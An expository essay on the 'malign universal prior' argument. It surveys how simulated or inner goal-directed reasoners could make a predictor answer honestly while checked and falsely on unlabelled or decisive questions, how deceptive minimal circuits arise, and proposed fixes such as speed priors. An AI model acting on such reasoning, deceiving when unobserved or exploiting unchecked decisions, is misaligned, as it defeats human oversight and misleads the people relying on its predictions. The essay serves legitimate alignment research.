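The critic then asked how anyone could know that the winning program would generalise well and have no goals of its own. The defender cited the error bounds. The critic replied that the bounds are asymptotic or apply to averages, so a program with goals could wait arbitrarily long before making a useful false prediction. The critic offered perhaps $400 for a post showing why this was wrong. The defender said that the bound covers the total expected error over all the data. The critic already knew this, and answered that programs with goals also predict very well overall and so stay well below the bound.

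The defender was right about the form of the bound. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives such a bound for a learner that predicts the label of each question and then receives the true label. The learner's total expected loss is at most the total loss of any program within the limits on length, memory and time, plus the length of that program's shortest version. The bound holds after any number of labels. It doesn't assume that later questions resemble earlier ones, so it still applies when the people outside move on from small questions to the year-long one. It guarantees good predictions only if some program within the limits predicts the human well, and Bushnaq concedes that some problems probably have no such program. Hirahara and Nanashima, in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, construct an efficient learner with a comparable guarantee for sequences that randomised machines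 can generate efficiently, but their result rests on an assumption about time-bounded program length.

But the critic was right about what the bound does not rule out. If the honest model is 1,000 bits long and makes no mistakes, the bound allows an average loss of a thousandth of a bit per label over a million labels. A predictor that copies the human on 999,999 labels and gives the true answer a probability of 2^(−10) on the one that matters loses 10 bits, which is 1% of the total the bound allows. A comment on *Proof idea SLT to AIT* quotes Hutter's version, in which the number of sizeable deviations is at most proportional to the complexity of the environment. That version also doesn't restrict when the deviations happen.

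However well the learner gets to know the human, the allowance cannot shrink below the loss still to come. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives a bound on that loss that depends on how complex the true source is given the data so far, plus a term for how untypical the data are of that source. A long record of a person's answers should greatly reduce the complexity of what remains to be learned about them. But in the example above, the simulators cause 100 bits of loss after the millionth label, so no valid bound on the loss remaining at that point can be lower than 100 bits.

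Computable substitutes for the universal prior may have weaker guarantees. With the universal prior, the predictor's beliefs about the whole future of a computable source converge to the truth, so sizeable errors eventually stop if the labels keep coming. For the speed prior, Leike derives convergence only on average, and only for sources whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time. He also gives an example of what convergence on average permits. Suppose a human always answers yes, and the predictor is certain of yes except at labels 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it gives yes a probability of only 50%. It makes this error 20 times in the first million labels, and its average error tends to zero, but the errors never stop.

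### Waiting for the interference

Wyeth argues that the passage of time should count as evidence against the simulators. A complete description of a simulated world has to include when somebody interferes with it. Together, these descriptions amount to a single hypothesis that the usual physics holds until an unknown pivotal moment. Every pivotal moment that passes without interference is evidence against this hypothesis.

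Pivotal moments also grow rarer, because Wyeth counts as pivotal only moments that have a short description and that the simulators care about. There are fewer than 2^21 programs of 20 bits or less, so at most about two million of the first trillion moments, or one in 500,000, have descriptions that short. Wyeth concludes that people in the target world should eventually learn that nobody is going to interfere.

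"Eventually" may be a long time. Suppose the simulators would interfere at each pivotal moment with a probability of one half. Each moment that passes without interference then reduces their lead by one bit, so a 100-bit lead lasts for 100 such moments, which is about eight years if they come monthly and a century if they come yearly. Wyeth accepts that the fear of interference could affect people's decisions for many years, especially around important moments.

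Wei Dai's simulators, who restart their replicas after each interference, can only delay losing their lead, though they were supposed to keep it forever. The prior fixes the total weight of all simulator hypotheses at the start, and every replica's weight comes out of that total. As more labels arrive, the combined weight of the hypotheses whose predictions will differ from the human's labels but haven't yet must shrink to zero, though nobody can compute when it will be small enough to be harmless.

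### When the label arrives

These calculations assume that the human's answer always arrives. How much the simulators lose and gain from an error depends on when the answer arrives.

| When the true label arrives | Example | Cost of a false prediction to the simulators | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone acts | The human reviews a plan before anyone carries it out | 10 bits | None |
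| After the decision | The sealed room | 10 bits | Influence over the decision |
| Never | A goal taken from centuries of simulated reflection | None | Influence over every decision that uses the prediction |

If people always wait for the human's answer before acting, the simulators have no reason to make errors. The predictor's record will then be flawless, but people will have learned nothing about how it behaves when they don't wait. They also gain little from the prediction, since they already have the answer.

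In the sealed room, if simulators with a thousandth of the group's weight hold back from each false text, a 100-bit lead lets the group write one a year for ten years. The people would surely stop trusting the predictor long before then, but that helps only if the first program they ran did no lasting damage.

The simulators can be wrong about every question that never gets a label without losing any weight. In Bushnaq's derivation, the total loss is a sum over the labels that the learner receives, so an unlabelled question adds no term to it. This is a problem even when the simulators' lead is small. If they are ahead of the honest model by 10 bits, a single correction would bring the two level, but the learner never receives one on these questions.

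A learner's own actions can leave questions unlabelled. Suppose it predicts the human's verdict on each of 1,000 plans and submits only the one most likely to be approved. The simulators can falsely predict rejection for 999 plans and truthfully predict approval for the plan they prefer. The human approves it, as predicted, and nobody checks the 999 false predictions. The critic in the 2025 exchange also raised this possibility, mentioning false predictions about options that are unlikely to be chosen. The simulators can't get approval for a plan the human would reject, but they can choose any plan the human would accept, including one whose harm the human would overlook.

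### Objectives that agree on every label

Feedback is even less help to a learner that infers an objective, because no label specifies the objective. Suppose a human has approved or rejected 1,000 reports. The objective could be that reports should be true, or that they should look true to this person. If the first is combined with a rule that the person overlooks certain errors, both explain the same 1,000 verdicts. A learner pursuing either objective would act the same way where the person can spot a falsehood, but differently where the person can't. Another thousand verdicts of the same sort wouldn't change the relative weights of the two explanations, so the one with the shorter description would still have more weight.

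In this case, even a label for every question wouldn't be enough. An objective that reverses everything the human wants, combined with a rule that the human always picks the worse option, reproduces every choice the human could make. Describing this pair takes only a few more bits than describing the correct one. With a complete set of labels, a learner that only predicts could make no further errors, but a learner that pursues an objective could still pursue the opposite of what the human wants.

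*How likely are malign priors over objectives* discusses a related argument, that the data determine a system's predictions but not its utility function. The post objects that training acts directly on behaviour and only indirectly on beliefs. It argues that this leaves only the claim that a system gets more data about whether its predictions are correct than about utility, and that how much this matters depends on the prior. This dependence is clear for a universal prior, since hypotheses that fit the labels equally well keep their initial relative weights.

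Hostile reasoners can exploit this freedom, and they can also distort the evidence about the human. Two commenters under Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* agreed that inferring a utility function from a teacher only moves the problem, because the reasoners can distort the learner's predictions of what the teacher will do. The learner then fits a utility function to actions the teacher will never take.

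One of the two suggested a partial defence based on where hypotheses disagree. The malicious hypothesis can't depart from the teacher all the time, because every departure the learner observes reduces its weight. The simulated reasoners behind it would therefore have it depart only late, so a long period of passive observation gives no protection. But if the learner knows which future times it is uncertain about, it can discount them heavily and infer only what the teacher wants until then. It would learn the teacher's instrumental goals, meaning things wanted as a means to something later, such as keeping the laboratory secure. A reply called this a decent approach for people who are satisfied with instrumental goals and plan to build on them in stages.

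The defence works only if the learner is uncertain when the errors occur. In the table of ten errors, the honest model has so little weight that the learner is confident every time and would discount nothing. The commenter recognised this and wanted a separate change to make the weights of the correct and malicious hypotheses similar before relying on uncertainty.

### Which labels to collect

A million labels on small questions teach a predictor a great deal about the human and eliminate many poor models, but they don't reduce the weight of hostile reasoners who answer small questions correctly. Only labels on decisions worth influencing could do that, and they protect people only if they arrive before anyone acts. The people outside the sealed room could ask the human to come out every month, enter the text written so far, and act only on the confirmed part. The hostile reasoners would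 then copy the human until the first month whose text people used without waiting for confirmation. So every step that can't be undone has to wait for its own label, which gives up much of the time the predictor was meant to save.

People who can't label everything can check a random sample. If they send one question in 100 to the human, chosen by a draw that the simulators can't foresee, each false prediction reduces the simulators' lead by a tenth of a bit on average. A 100-bit lead then allows about 1,000 false predictions and a 10-bit lead about 100, whereas without any checks the simulators could make an unlimited number. The sample has to include plans that the learner rejected, or false predictions of rejection still won't reduce the lead.

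When a learner infers objectives from feedback, the useful questions are those on which the candidate objectives disagree. For example, showing the human a report along with the errors they would otherwise miss would help the learner tell whether they want true reports or convincing ones. But no verdict would distinguish the correct objective from its reversal, so the learner must assume something about how people choose before labels can help there.

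Picking good questions by hand requires guessing where the hypotheses' predictions will differ. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* describes an imitation learner that decides for itself when to ask questions, and its questions become rare over time.

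## Which learners that can be built are exposed

So far, the predictor in the sealed room has been one that nobody can build. People deciding whether to trust a real system need to know whether simulators would have any weight in a learner with limited computing power. Published arguments go both ways, and nobody seems to have tested the question directly by experiment.

### What a time limit removes

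No buildable predictor can match the universal prior on every computable sequence. For any program that predicts the next bit from the bits so far, a second program can generate a computable sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of its guess. The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong. The second program is only slightly longer than the predictor, and the universal prior would make at most as many mistakes on the sequence as the second program has bits.

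A buildable learner therefore can't inherit the full error bound, and it may not inherit the universal prior's other properties either. Critics object that the choice of machine is arbitrary, and defenders reply that the priors for different machines agree in the long run. Critics also object that the prior is incomputable, and defenders point to computable approximations. But those approximations don't always agree in the long run, so someone who relies on the second reply can't assume the first. Likewise, even if simulators dominate the universal prior, someone still has to show that they have weight in a particular approximation.

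A limit on running time makes this harder to show. The critic in the dispute under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* noted that such a limit usually excludes our own universe as a hypothesis. The Earth alone contains about 10^51 electrons. A machine that had performed 10^18 operations a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^35 by now, so it would need more than 10^15 times as long to update each electron once. Any practical limit excludes both the honest model that simulates our universe from the beginning and every program that simulates a world whose inhabitants evolve and then simulate our universe in detail. The earlier comparison of bits therefore no longer applies.

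In August 2022, Charlie Steiner published a LessWrong post titled *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* He argued that anyone who had a working universal prior shouldn't trust it with an important decision, but that nobody has one. On his view, the learners people do build, such as neural networks of fixed size, are unaffected by hypotheses they can't compute.

The same reasoning suggests that exposure depends on how rarely such predictors are used. If people use one only once in the history of the universe, reasoners elsewhere need very few bits to pick out that occasion. If everybody uses one all the time, the reasoners need about as many bits as the honest model to pick out a particular use, so the anthropic update saves them almost no bits. Even then, the first important use would be easy to pick out.

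Wyeth guessed that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. He adds that any robot would have to use some approximation, and that Christiano's argument may or may not apply to it. He also isn't sure that the question has any relevance to AI alignment.

### Reasoning about simulators without running them

Kosoy thinks limits on computing power give little protection. In her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, she objects to Xu's suggestion that the problem comes from peculiarities of Solomonoff induction, such as its indifference to running time. She expects the problem to threaten any sufficiently powerful Cartesian learner. Such a learner wouldn't need to run the simulators' program, just as a weather forecaster can expect a storm without tracking every molecule of air.

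In her story, wizards summon a being they call the Holy One, and the spell also gives it a strong desire to help whoever summoned it. To explain why it is the Holy One and not somebody else, it develops "metacosmology", a theory of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what the resulting civilisations want. It can't predict any of these universes in detail, but it can estimate what is common among them.

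The Holy One concludes that many civilisations would simulate a scene like this one from its point of view, precisely to make it believe that it is in a simulation. It decides that the simulators are its true summoners and sets out to serve them. In an alternative ending, it instead estimates how the simulators will later alter the simulation, so that events no longer follow the world's apparent laws.

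Kosoy's review takes three conditions from this story:

- The learner favours simple explanations.
- It is a Cartesian learner, so each of its hypotheses needs a bridge rule, and the simulators' hypothesis gains by needing a shorter one.
- It has enough reasoning power to work out metacosmology.

Kosoy argues that every powerful learner needs a preference for simple explanations, so she counts neural networks and learners that favour fast programs among those at risk. She also considers it very dangerous to rely on a learner being too weak for metacosmology, because that protection disappears as the learner improves. This leaves the Cartesian design as the condition that engineers could change. Kosoy doesn't offer a proof and leaves a formal analysis for the future. She says it would have to cover learners whose hypotheses are too complex for them to compute.

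Humans are a possible counterexample, since they are capable reasoners and hardly ever act on arguments about who might be simulating them. A commenter under the review couldn't imagine being more than 95% confident in any such argument, and was sure that none would be a reason to stab a family member. Kosoy asked the commenter to suppose that metacosmology showed, with high confidence, that the simulators would revive the whole family in heaven if the stabbing took place and send them all to hell if it didn't. She pointed out that surgeons also cut people open for their own good. She thought the commenter resisted because nobody actually knows metacosmology. If the theory explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain, people might take it more seriously.

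The commenter asked why an AI with a humanlike prior would accept an argument that Kosoy herself doesn't act on. Part of her answer was that how strong the argument is depends on who is considering it. Simulators have a reason to simulate the Holy One but little reason to simulate a milkmaid. In the sealed room example, the predictor could accept the argument about itself while the human inside had good reason to reject it. This answer explains how the two could disagree but doesn't show that a predictor would ever find the argument convincing.

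### An oracle that thinks it is simulated

David Matolcsi argues that the universal prior isn't essential to the problem. His *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* (2024) imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity is deciding whether to go to war with neighbouring aliens or give in to their territorial demands. People ask the oracle how likely their President is to approve of each choice ten years later.

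By any normal calculation, the President is more likely to be satisfied with a war than with giving in. But the oracle also considers that simulating only an oracle at a decisive moment would take little compute. There may be millions of such simulations for every real oracle, so it concludes that it is probably in one. It reasons that a natural candidate for running them is a civilisation that wants to influence oracles in other universes, and it estimates that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values. It therefore expects the simulators to show it a satisfied President if humanity gives in and a dissatisfied one if humanity fights, so its predictions favour giving in.

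The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated oracles for each real one, and the simulators always show approval after a surrender and never after a war. Suppose also that the real President would approve of a war with 90% probability and of a surrender with 20% probability.

| How the oracle counts its possible situations | Approval after war | Approval after surrender |
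|---|---|---|
| Real world only | 90% | 20% |
| Every simulated or real oracle counts equally | 0.09% | 99.9% |
| The real oracle counts a million times as much as a simulated one | 89.9% | 20.1% |

Matolcsi thinks the biggest mistake was asking for the probabilities in the second row, because people who care about the total consequences of their decisions need something like the third. A decision in the real world may determine what happens to a large part of the universe, while a decision in a simulation affects only the few resources the simulators have allotted to it. So he thinks people should act almost as if they were in the real world, even if they believe they are probably simulated.

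The oracle and the people it advises also disagree about what exists. A farmer whose planet the treaty hands over protests that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle replies that he would have a point if he existed beyond the one sentence it has heard from him. But Matolcsi thinks the oracle could go wrong even if it assumed that everybody on Earth exists, because simulating the whole planet would still take few resources compared with the influence the simulators might gain over an entire universe.

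This version avoids the objection from time limits because the simulators can live in a universe like ours and run many simulations, and the oracle needs only reasonable guesses about them. Matolcsi therefore considers the disputes about very simple worlds and the incomputability of the prior distractions. His argument requires an estimate of how many such simulations civilisations run and for what purpose, and that estimate is as uncertain as the number of bits in a simple world. It also assumes a superintelligent system that considers only its own future observations, and people who act on its answers. He concedes that the problem is unlikely to matter in practice any time soon, and that truthful oracles are hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

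A commenter under Wyeth's post argued that any prior is dangerous if it gives somebody's universe a few orders of magnitude too much weight, since agents there can exploit the error. Wyeth replied that most of the obstacles he had raised apply to these versions too, and that a prior which gives little probability to being simulated should at least avoid this problem. The commenter later agreed that the problem was unlikely to arise in practice, but for a different reason. The commenter expected early superintelligent systems to reason with rough heuristics, as people do, and to reject such offers out of common sense. Later systems would adopt a formal method of reasoning only after considering the known ways to exploit one. The thread contains no evidence for these predictions.

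### Guessing what the simulators want

Believing in simulators changes a learner's predictions only if the learner also forms a view about what the simulators will do. Steiner's side of the debate doubts that the learner could do this by abstract reasoning. Beings in a universe with simple laws need not have simple desires, as our universe illustrates. It is also hard to work out how their desires would affect a particular bit of a prediction without running their world.

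There may be exceptions. If somebody wired the predictor to a bomb that could destroy our universe and set the bomb to explode when the next bit was 1, most simulators who wanted something from our universe would presumably send a 0. Matolcsi suggests a more general exception, which is that all possible simulators would benefit if people ceded power to an AI system that would estimate the simulators' values and then serve them. On this view, an oracle could give advice that benefits the simulators without knowing their values in advance.

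Suppose a learner predicts whether the human in the sealed room will approve a plan. Without simulators, it would put the probability at 90%. Now suppose it is 99% sure it is in a simulation whose owners intend to interfere at some point.

| The learner's beliefs about the interference | Predicted probability of approval |
|---|---|
| It happens on this plan, and either verdict is equally likely | 50.4% |
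| It happens on this plan, and rejection is 60% likely | 40.5% |
| It happens on one plan in 1,000, and rejection is 60% likely | 89.95% |

In the first case, the learner's predictions become nearly useless but don't favour anybody. In the second, a slight lean in what the simulators want is enough to reverse the verdict. In the third, the learner is just as sure that it is in a simulation, but its prediction barely changes because it has no reason to expect interference now. To influence the learner, the simulators need it to know both what they want and when they would interfere. A learner that writes out the human's year-long answer would need much more information, because a 60% lean towards rejection isn't enough to determine a text.

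Abstract reasoning by the learner makes the simulators' task easier in one respect. In Christiano's original argument, the reasoners must reproduce every recorded bit, including the human's typing errors. A learner that only believes it may be simulated can use its ordinary predictions for everything up to the interference. The hypothesis that it is simulated then fits the record exactly as well as its best model of the human, and nobody has to simulate the laboratory. But the prior weight of that hypothesis now depends on the learner's own estimate of how common such simulators are.

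### Reasoners inside a neural network

Xu mentions that Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to the implicit prior of neural networks. A network has an implicit prior because many settings of its parameters fit the training data and training finds some of them more easily than others. Christiano thinks this prior, like the universal one, is a poor description of what people believe, and that a reasoner inside it could use a better prior.

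A universal prior contains other priors as programs. If a program of c bits computes a prior Q, the universal prior gives any data at least 2^(−c) times the probability that Q gives them. Suppose a reasoner takes 300 bits to specify, and its own prior gives the human's record 2^1000 times the probability that direct models of the human give it. The reasoner's predictions then outweigh the direct ones by 700 bits, a factor of 2^700. These numbers are invented, but a reasoner can improve on choosing programs at random before it sees any data. It can consider only worlds in which it exists and its choices matter, which rules out most programs.

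For a neural network, this would mean that training produces a network containing something that reasons about the question and answers well because doing so serves its goals. Christiano finds this especially plausible for informal questions in ordinary language, where a good answer depends on working out what people mean. Many goals would give such a reasoner a motive to predict accurately while people were checking. If its real goal had nothing to do with prediction, it might make deliberate errors once nobody could check. Christiano also worries that a reasoner that has learned to answer checkable questions may answer uncheckable ones badly without any hostile intent. He is unsure how serious these problems are in practice, but thinks they are huge obstacles in theory.

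For a trained network, the argument no longer needs another universe, so its connection to the sealed room is weaker than it first appears. The universal prior contains simulated beings because it ignores running time, which allows a tiny program to run a world until life evolves. A trained network has a fixed size and limited computation. It would contain a goal-directed reasoner only if such a reasoner were an efficient way to predict the training data. We can't learn whether this is so from an estimate of how many bits the Game of Life needs. A time limit that removes the simulated worlds may also fail to remove a reasoner inside the network.

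Kosoy describes a case between the two. She thinks a Cartesian learner can learn to reason about the world as a physicist does, by adopting a hypothesis that is itself a reasoner. This inner reasoner represents itself as part of the world and aims to be a successful hypothesis in the learner. It has to be computationally simpler than the learner, which makes it less efficient. Kosoy suggests that people may do physics this way, and that this may be why science took so long to develop. Such a reasoner might be less vulnerable to simulators, but she warns that its goals would differ from those of the learner's builders. She has not worked out detailed examples.

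Xu's post includes speculation that, for unimportant predictions, the best-performing programs may contain beings who simply want to predict well. Even these beings could be dangerous, because they might want to make our universe more predictable. Xu calls this section of the post highly experimental and warns that guesses about such beings' preferences are likely to contain errors.

### Language models as predictors

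Language models are natural candidates for exposure because developers first train them to predict text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating a language model as a predictive model of the world as observed through a "camera", the whole process by which events lead people to write text, websites publish it, and developers collect and filter it for training. To predict the data well, the model has to represent both the world and the camera. The camera plays the same role as a bridge rule, so a model that fits this description resembles a Cartesian learner in the respect that matters to Kosoy.

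One use they describe closely resembles the sealed room. People give the model text showing that a researcher has begun a project, then ask for text showing the outcome a year later. The model has to infer what the researcher does in the meantime. People would get the result of a year's work without waiting a year or having the researcher do it.

The model infers whichever hidden events best explain the text it receives, even if they are surprising. Hubinger and colleagues consider a model that receives text saying that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. If the model has little information about him, it may infer that he wanted to go home to his family. If its information includes that he grew up in the Bay Area, it may infer that there was an earthquake. Similarly, a model could in principle explain an unusual prompt by inferring that somebody is simulating the scene. People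 can't prevent this by telling the model that nobody is simulating the scene, because they can condition it only on observations, not on facts about the world, and a simulation could contain the same statement.

A less exotic danger arises in the same setting. Some of the text that the model predicts may come from AI systems, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model may predict the output of a hostile one unnoticed. In the example of the researcher, the model might infer that an AI system wrote the report on the year's work, and its readers would then get whatever that system would have wanted them to read. As with Christiano's simulators, a hostile author would determine the answer, but this one would come from our own world and would need no advantage in description length. The proposed remedy is to choose prompts that make human authors more likely.

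Real language models may not be predictive models. Hubinger and colleagues list alternatives, including a loose collection of heuristics, a general learner, and a deceptive agent seeking power. They think language models trained only on text can plausibly be described as predictive models, but they are less sure about models trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape the model's behaviour. They also expect a model to represent the writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant parts of the world, because detail about distant things improves its predictions less. A civilisation in another universe would be about as distant as anything could be, so ordinary training would do little to make the model represent one.

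Kosoy's condition about reasoning power is the hardest to assess in a language model. The model's training data include discussions of the simulation argument and of Christiano's argument, so it can write a fluent account of metacosmology without using metacosmology to make predictions. It can also continue a story about a simulated oracle without giving any weight to the idea that it is itself simulated.

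Some researchers describe transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, as approximations to Solomonoff induction. Even if this is accurate for ordinary text, it doesn't settle whether transformers are exposed. The honest model and the simulator hypotheses make the same predictions on ordinary text, so a network could match the universal prior closely there whether or not it gives the simulators any weight. The difference would show only at a decision that simulators would want to influence. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a trained predictor changes its predictions because it gives weight to being simulated, so the case that current language models are exposed in this way still rests on an analogy.

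A model's exposure may also depend on how people use it. Another reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argued that hostile reasoners are a problem only in particular environments. The guarantee that they eventually lose influence fails if the data depend on the predictor's own output, as they do for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. The reviewer expected the problem to disappear once researchers had a good theory of learners that are part of the world they predict.

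A reply argued that hostile behaviour is possible if people can't get feedback on some important decisions and the reasoners can recognise those decisions. This condition is simpler and doesn't depend on whether the learner affects its data. The reviewer accepted that it came closer to the central problem.

Under this condition, the same language model could be safe in one job and exposed in another. A programmer who tests every line of its code before using it loses a few minutes to an error. But if someone asks the model for the results of a research project that nobody will carry out, no test will ever show whether its answer is what the researcher would have written.

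## Changing the prior

If simulators may outweigh the honest model, one possible fix is to change the prior. To work, the new prior must lengthen the simulators' programs, relative to the honest one, by more than the simulators' lead. Under the Game of Life guess, that lead was 194 bits, including the saving on location.

### Charging for running time

The simulators' programs are short but extremely slow, which suggests making slow programs pay. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed a prior of this kind in 2002 and called it the speed prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse it together with a variant of their own. In the variant, a program p that takes t steps to print the data has the weight

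2^(−|p|) / t,

where |p| is its length in bits. Each doubling of the running time costs one bit, so a program that takes a million steps loses 20 bits and one that takes 10^120 steps loses 399.

This penalty applies to the honest model too, which is also enormously slow if it finds the sealed room by simulating our universe from the beginning. The simulators' program is slower still, because it runs a world until life evolves there and the inhabitants then run our universe inside it. But only the ratio of the two running times affects the ratio of the weights. If the simulators need a trillion steps of their world for each step of ours, and the wait for evolution is short by comparison, their program loses 40 bits of its lead over the honest model and keeps 154. It would have to be more than 10^58 times slower than the honest model to lose the whole lead.

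A faster honest model doesn't help much either. A model that described the human's brain directly could skip simulating the history of the universe, saving a few hundred bits on the penalty for computation time. But the description might take a hundred trillion bits.

Schmidhuber's original prior is worse in this respect. Filan and his co-authors show that, up to a constant factor, it gives a program the weight 2^(−2|p|) / t, which counts the length twice. A program that is 100 bits shorter than another can therefore be 2^200 times slower and still receive the same weight.

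The penalty for running time also weakens the guarantee on errors. For the variant, Filan and colleagues prove a bound for sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. If such a source is deterministic, the number of errors grows at most logarithmically with the number of labels, whereas the universal prior's errors stay below a fixed limit. For example, if the true program's running time grows with the cube of the number of labels, its penalty reaches 60 bits after a million labels. For Schmidhuber's prior, they prove a bound only for deterministic sequences and leave random sources as an open question, which is a drawback for predicting people. Computing the variant can take doubly exponential time, and neither prior is a practical learner.

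*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* tentatively suggests that the speed prior, which penalizes long computations, may help. The reasoners need so long to prepare that other programs may get more weight. But a universe with very fast reasoners could still get the most weight.

Jessica Taylor has a different reason to doubt the time penalty. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a program that reasons abstractly about how likely it is that Earth is a copy somebody has built, and bases its predictions on that. The program could be short and fast because it doesn't have to simulate the builders' world. A commenter asked how it could know what the builders would make the copy output without simulating them. But if it can make even a rough guess, the time penalty doesn't help. Suppose the best fast predictor of the human gives a 30% probability to interference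 on the next answer. The honest and hostile possibilities are then both inside one program with one running time, so no penalty on programs can separate them.

### Small circuits and the searches inside them

A stronger penalty on long computations would at least remove the simulated worlds. Taylor reports Christiano's view that neural networks without weight sharing are probably harmless. Weight sharing means using the same parameters at many points in a computation. Without it, every step needs its own parameters, so the penalty grows in proportion to the computation's length instead of the logarithm of its length. The same is true of circuits, which are networks of logic gates wired together without loops, because each operation needs its own gate. A computation of 10^60 steps takes roughly 10^60 gates, so no circuit of feasible size could simulate a universe.

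That leaves goal-directed reasoners that don't depend on a simulated universe. Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) asks whether the smallest circuit that does a task well can be deceptive, meaning that it behaves well during training only because this serves some other goal. One reason to hope it can't is that a deceptive circuit needs gates to determine whether training is over. Those gates don't help with the task, so an otherwise equal honest circuit should be smaller.

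Hubinger argues that the hope fails when the task involves learning. Consider a large collection of problems of the form "here are some labelled images, now label this one". A circuit that stores a solution to every problem grows with the collection, but a circuit that learns from the labelled images does not. If each stored solution takes a million gates and a general learner takes ten billion, the learner is smaller once there are more than 10,000 problems. Suppose that the smallest circuit with a given average score on the collection is a learner, and that on at least one problem it finds and runs a deceptive model.

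The collection can become a single merged task that begins by drawing one of the problems at random. A circuit reaches the required score on the merged task exactly when it reaches the required average on the collection. The smallest circuit for the merged task is therefore the same as the smallest circuit for the collection, and it sometimes runs a deceptive model.

The underlying problem is that the fastest way to search for a model doesn't find the fastest model. A fast search takes the models that are easiest to find, and Hubinger expects this to favour simple models, which brings back the problem of the simplicity prior. He calls the missing property "forwarding the guarantee", meaning that a penalty on the outer program would also make it penalise the programs it searches through.

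A commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception, so every step would still hold if "deceptive" were replaced with any other property of circuits. The proof also never uses the assumption that the circuit is searching. It shows that a question about a collection of tasks and a question about a single task have the same answer. The case for danger therefore rests on the assumption that a hurried search would find something deceptive. Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would search at all, because the requirement that removes deception as wasted computation should also remove the search and leave only its result. Hubinger replied that, for finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function, he would be surprised if anything were much faster than gradient descent, a search that starts somewhere and keeps moving downhill.

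The inner model runs inside the circuit, so its gates count towards the total and it can't simulate another universe either. This matters for Christiano's argument. If Hubinger is right, penalizing computation removes the simulators but may leave a compact reasoner with its own goals, like the one Christiano fears in trained neural networks.

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews attempts to forward the guarantee. One, by James Lucassen, restricts circuits to trees, in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate. Parts of a tree can't share work, so each part of the smallest tree should itself be the smallest that can do its job. But a tree has to recompute a result each time it needs it, and according to the review, trees are too limited to generalise or to solve interesting problems.

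### Mixing speed with simplicity

Penalizing programs for both length and running time might work better than penalizing either alone. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) compares three programs. The honest one stores a description of its task and pursues it. The simple deceptive one stores only some very simple goal, and works out each time that it should do the task for now. The fast deceptive one stores both goals and a test for whether training is over. It is longer and slower than the honest program, so any mix of the two penalties favors the honest program over it. The remaining comparison is between the honest program, which is faster, and the simple deceptive program, which is shorter.

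Whether a program that contains the task's description gets more weight than one that works it out again depends on how heavily the prior penalizes running time. Suppose the description takes 1,000 bits, and working it out again adds a million steps to a computation of ten million.

| Charge for time | Cost of the extra million steps | Program with more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, as in the 2016 variant | 0.14 bits | Simple deceptive, by about 1,000 bits |
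| One bit per 1,000 steps | 1,000 bits | Neither |
| One bit per 100 steps | 10,000 bits | Honest, by 9,000 bits |

These figures are invented, but the logarithmic charge would fail with almost any other figures. The post argues that storing a fact should usually take fewer resources than rediscovering it, since rediscovery means considering many wrong candidates. It offers the history of chess programs as loose support, because a few years of better heuristics helped as much as an exponential increase in computing power. It acknowledges that the intuition is vague.

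The same post quotes Hubinger's objection that such priors may generalise badly. In many experiments, as a neural network grows, its performance on new data improves, then worsens until the network is about large enough to fit its training data perfectly, then improves again. If size stands in for running time, the fastest model that fits the data would be at the worst point on this curve. The post responds that a moderate penalty on running time may do little harm.

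Paul Colognese, whose argument the 2022 review summarises, prefers limiting average running time to limiting the maximum, because a maximum leaves spare time on every easy input. But in the sealed room, a program can exploit an average limit too. If it answers a million small questions promptly and spends an extra billion steps on the one that matters, its average rises by only 1,000 steps. A learner that carries memory from one question to the next can also work out its strategy once and spread the computation over all of them, a weakness acknowledged in the 2022 post.

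### Making location cheap for the honest model

The other repairs address the bits that the simulators save on specifying location, rather than running time. In the comments under Taylor's post, Kosoy suggested letting hypotheses use the learner's own source code for few extra bits. An honest model could then replace coordinates with a rule like "find the place where this code is running". She also considered making models of physics, or the bridge rule itself, available for few extra bits. The aim was only to bring the correct hypothesis's prior probability into the same range as that of the hostile ones.

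If the rule is short, the simulators lose most of their 297-bit advantage on location, because the honest model now saves those bits too. On the Game of Life guess, the honest model would then lead by up to 103 bits. The difficulty is defining what it takes for a lump of matter to run a given program. Under a loose definition, the learner's code would count as running in places where nobody put it. Reasoners elsewhere could also run the code so that the rule picks out their copy.

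In 2021, in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy sketched a prior that treats physics and bridge rules differently. A hypothesis comes about in four steps:

1. Draw a world from the universal prior.
2. Draw a number n from a distribution that often gives very large values, such as one in which the probability of n is proportional to n^(−1−α), with α close to 0.
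3. Build a random finite automaton with n states. This is a machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between its states according to a fixed table, and here every entry in the table is random.
4. Feed the world's output through the automaton, and treat what comes out as the data.

The reasoning is that laws of physics should have short descriptions but may take a lot of computing, while a bridge rule should take little computing but may have a long description. With α at 0.01, about 81% of the automata have more than a billion states. Every hypothesis therefore has ample room for a long bridge rule, and Kosoy concluded that the simulators no longer have an advantage from needing only a short one. She thought it should be possible to prove that two agents in the same universe, with roughly the same information, reach similar conclusions as α approaches 0.

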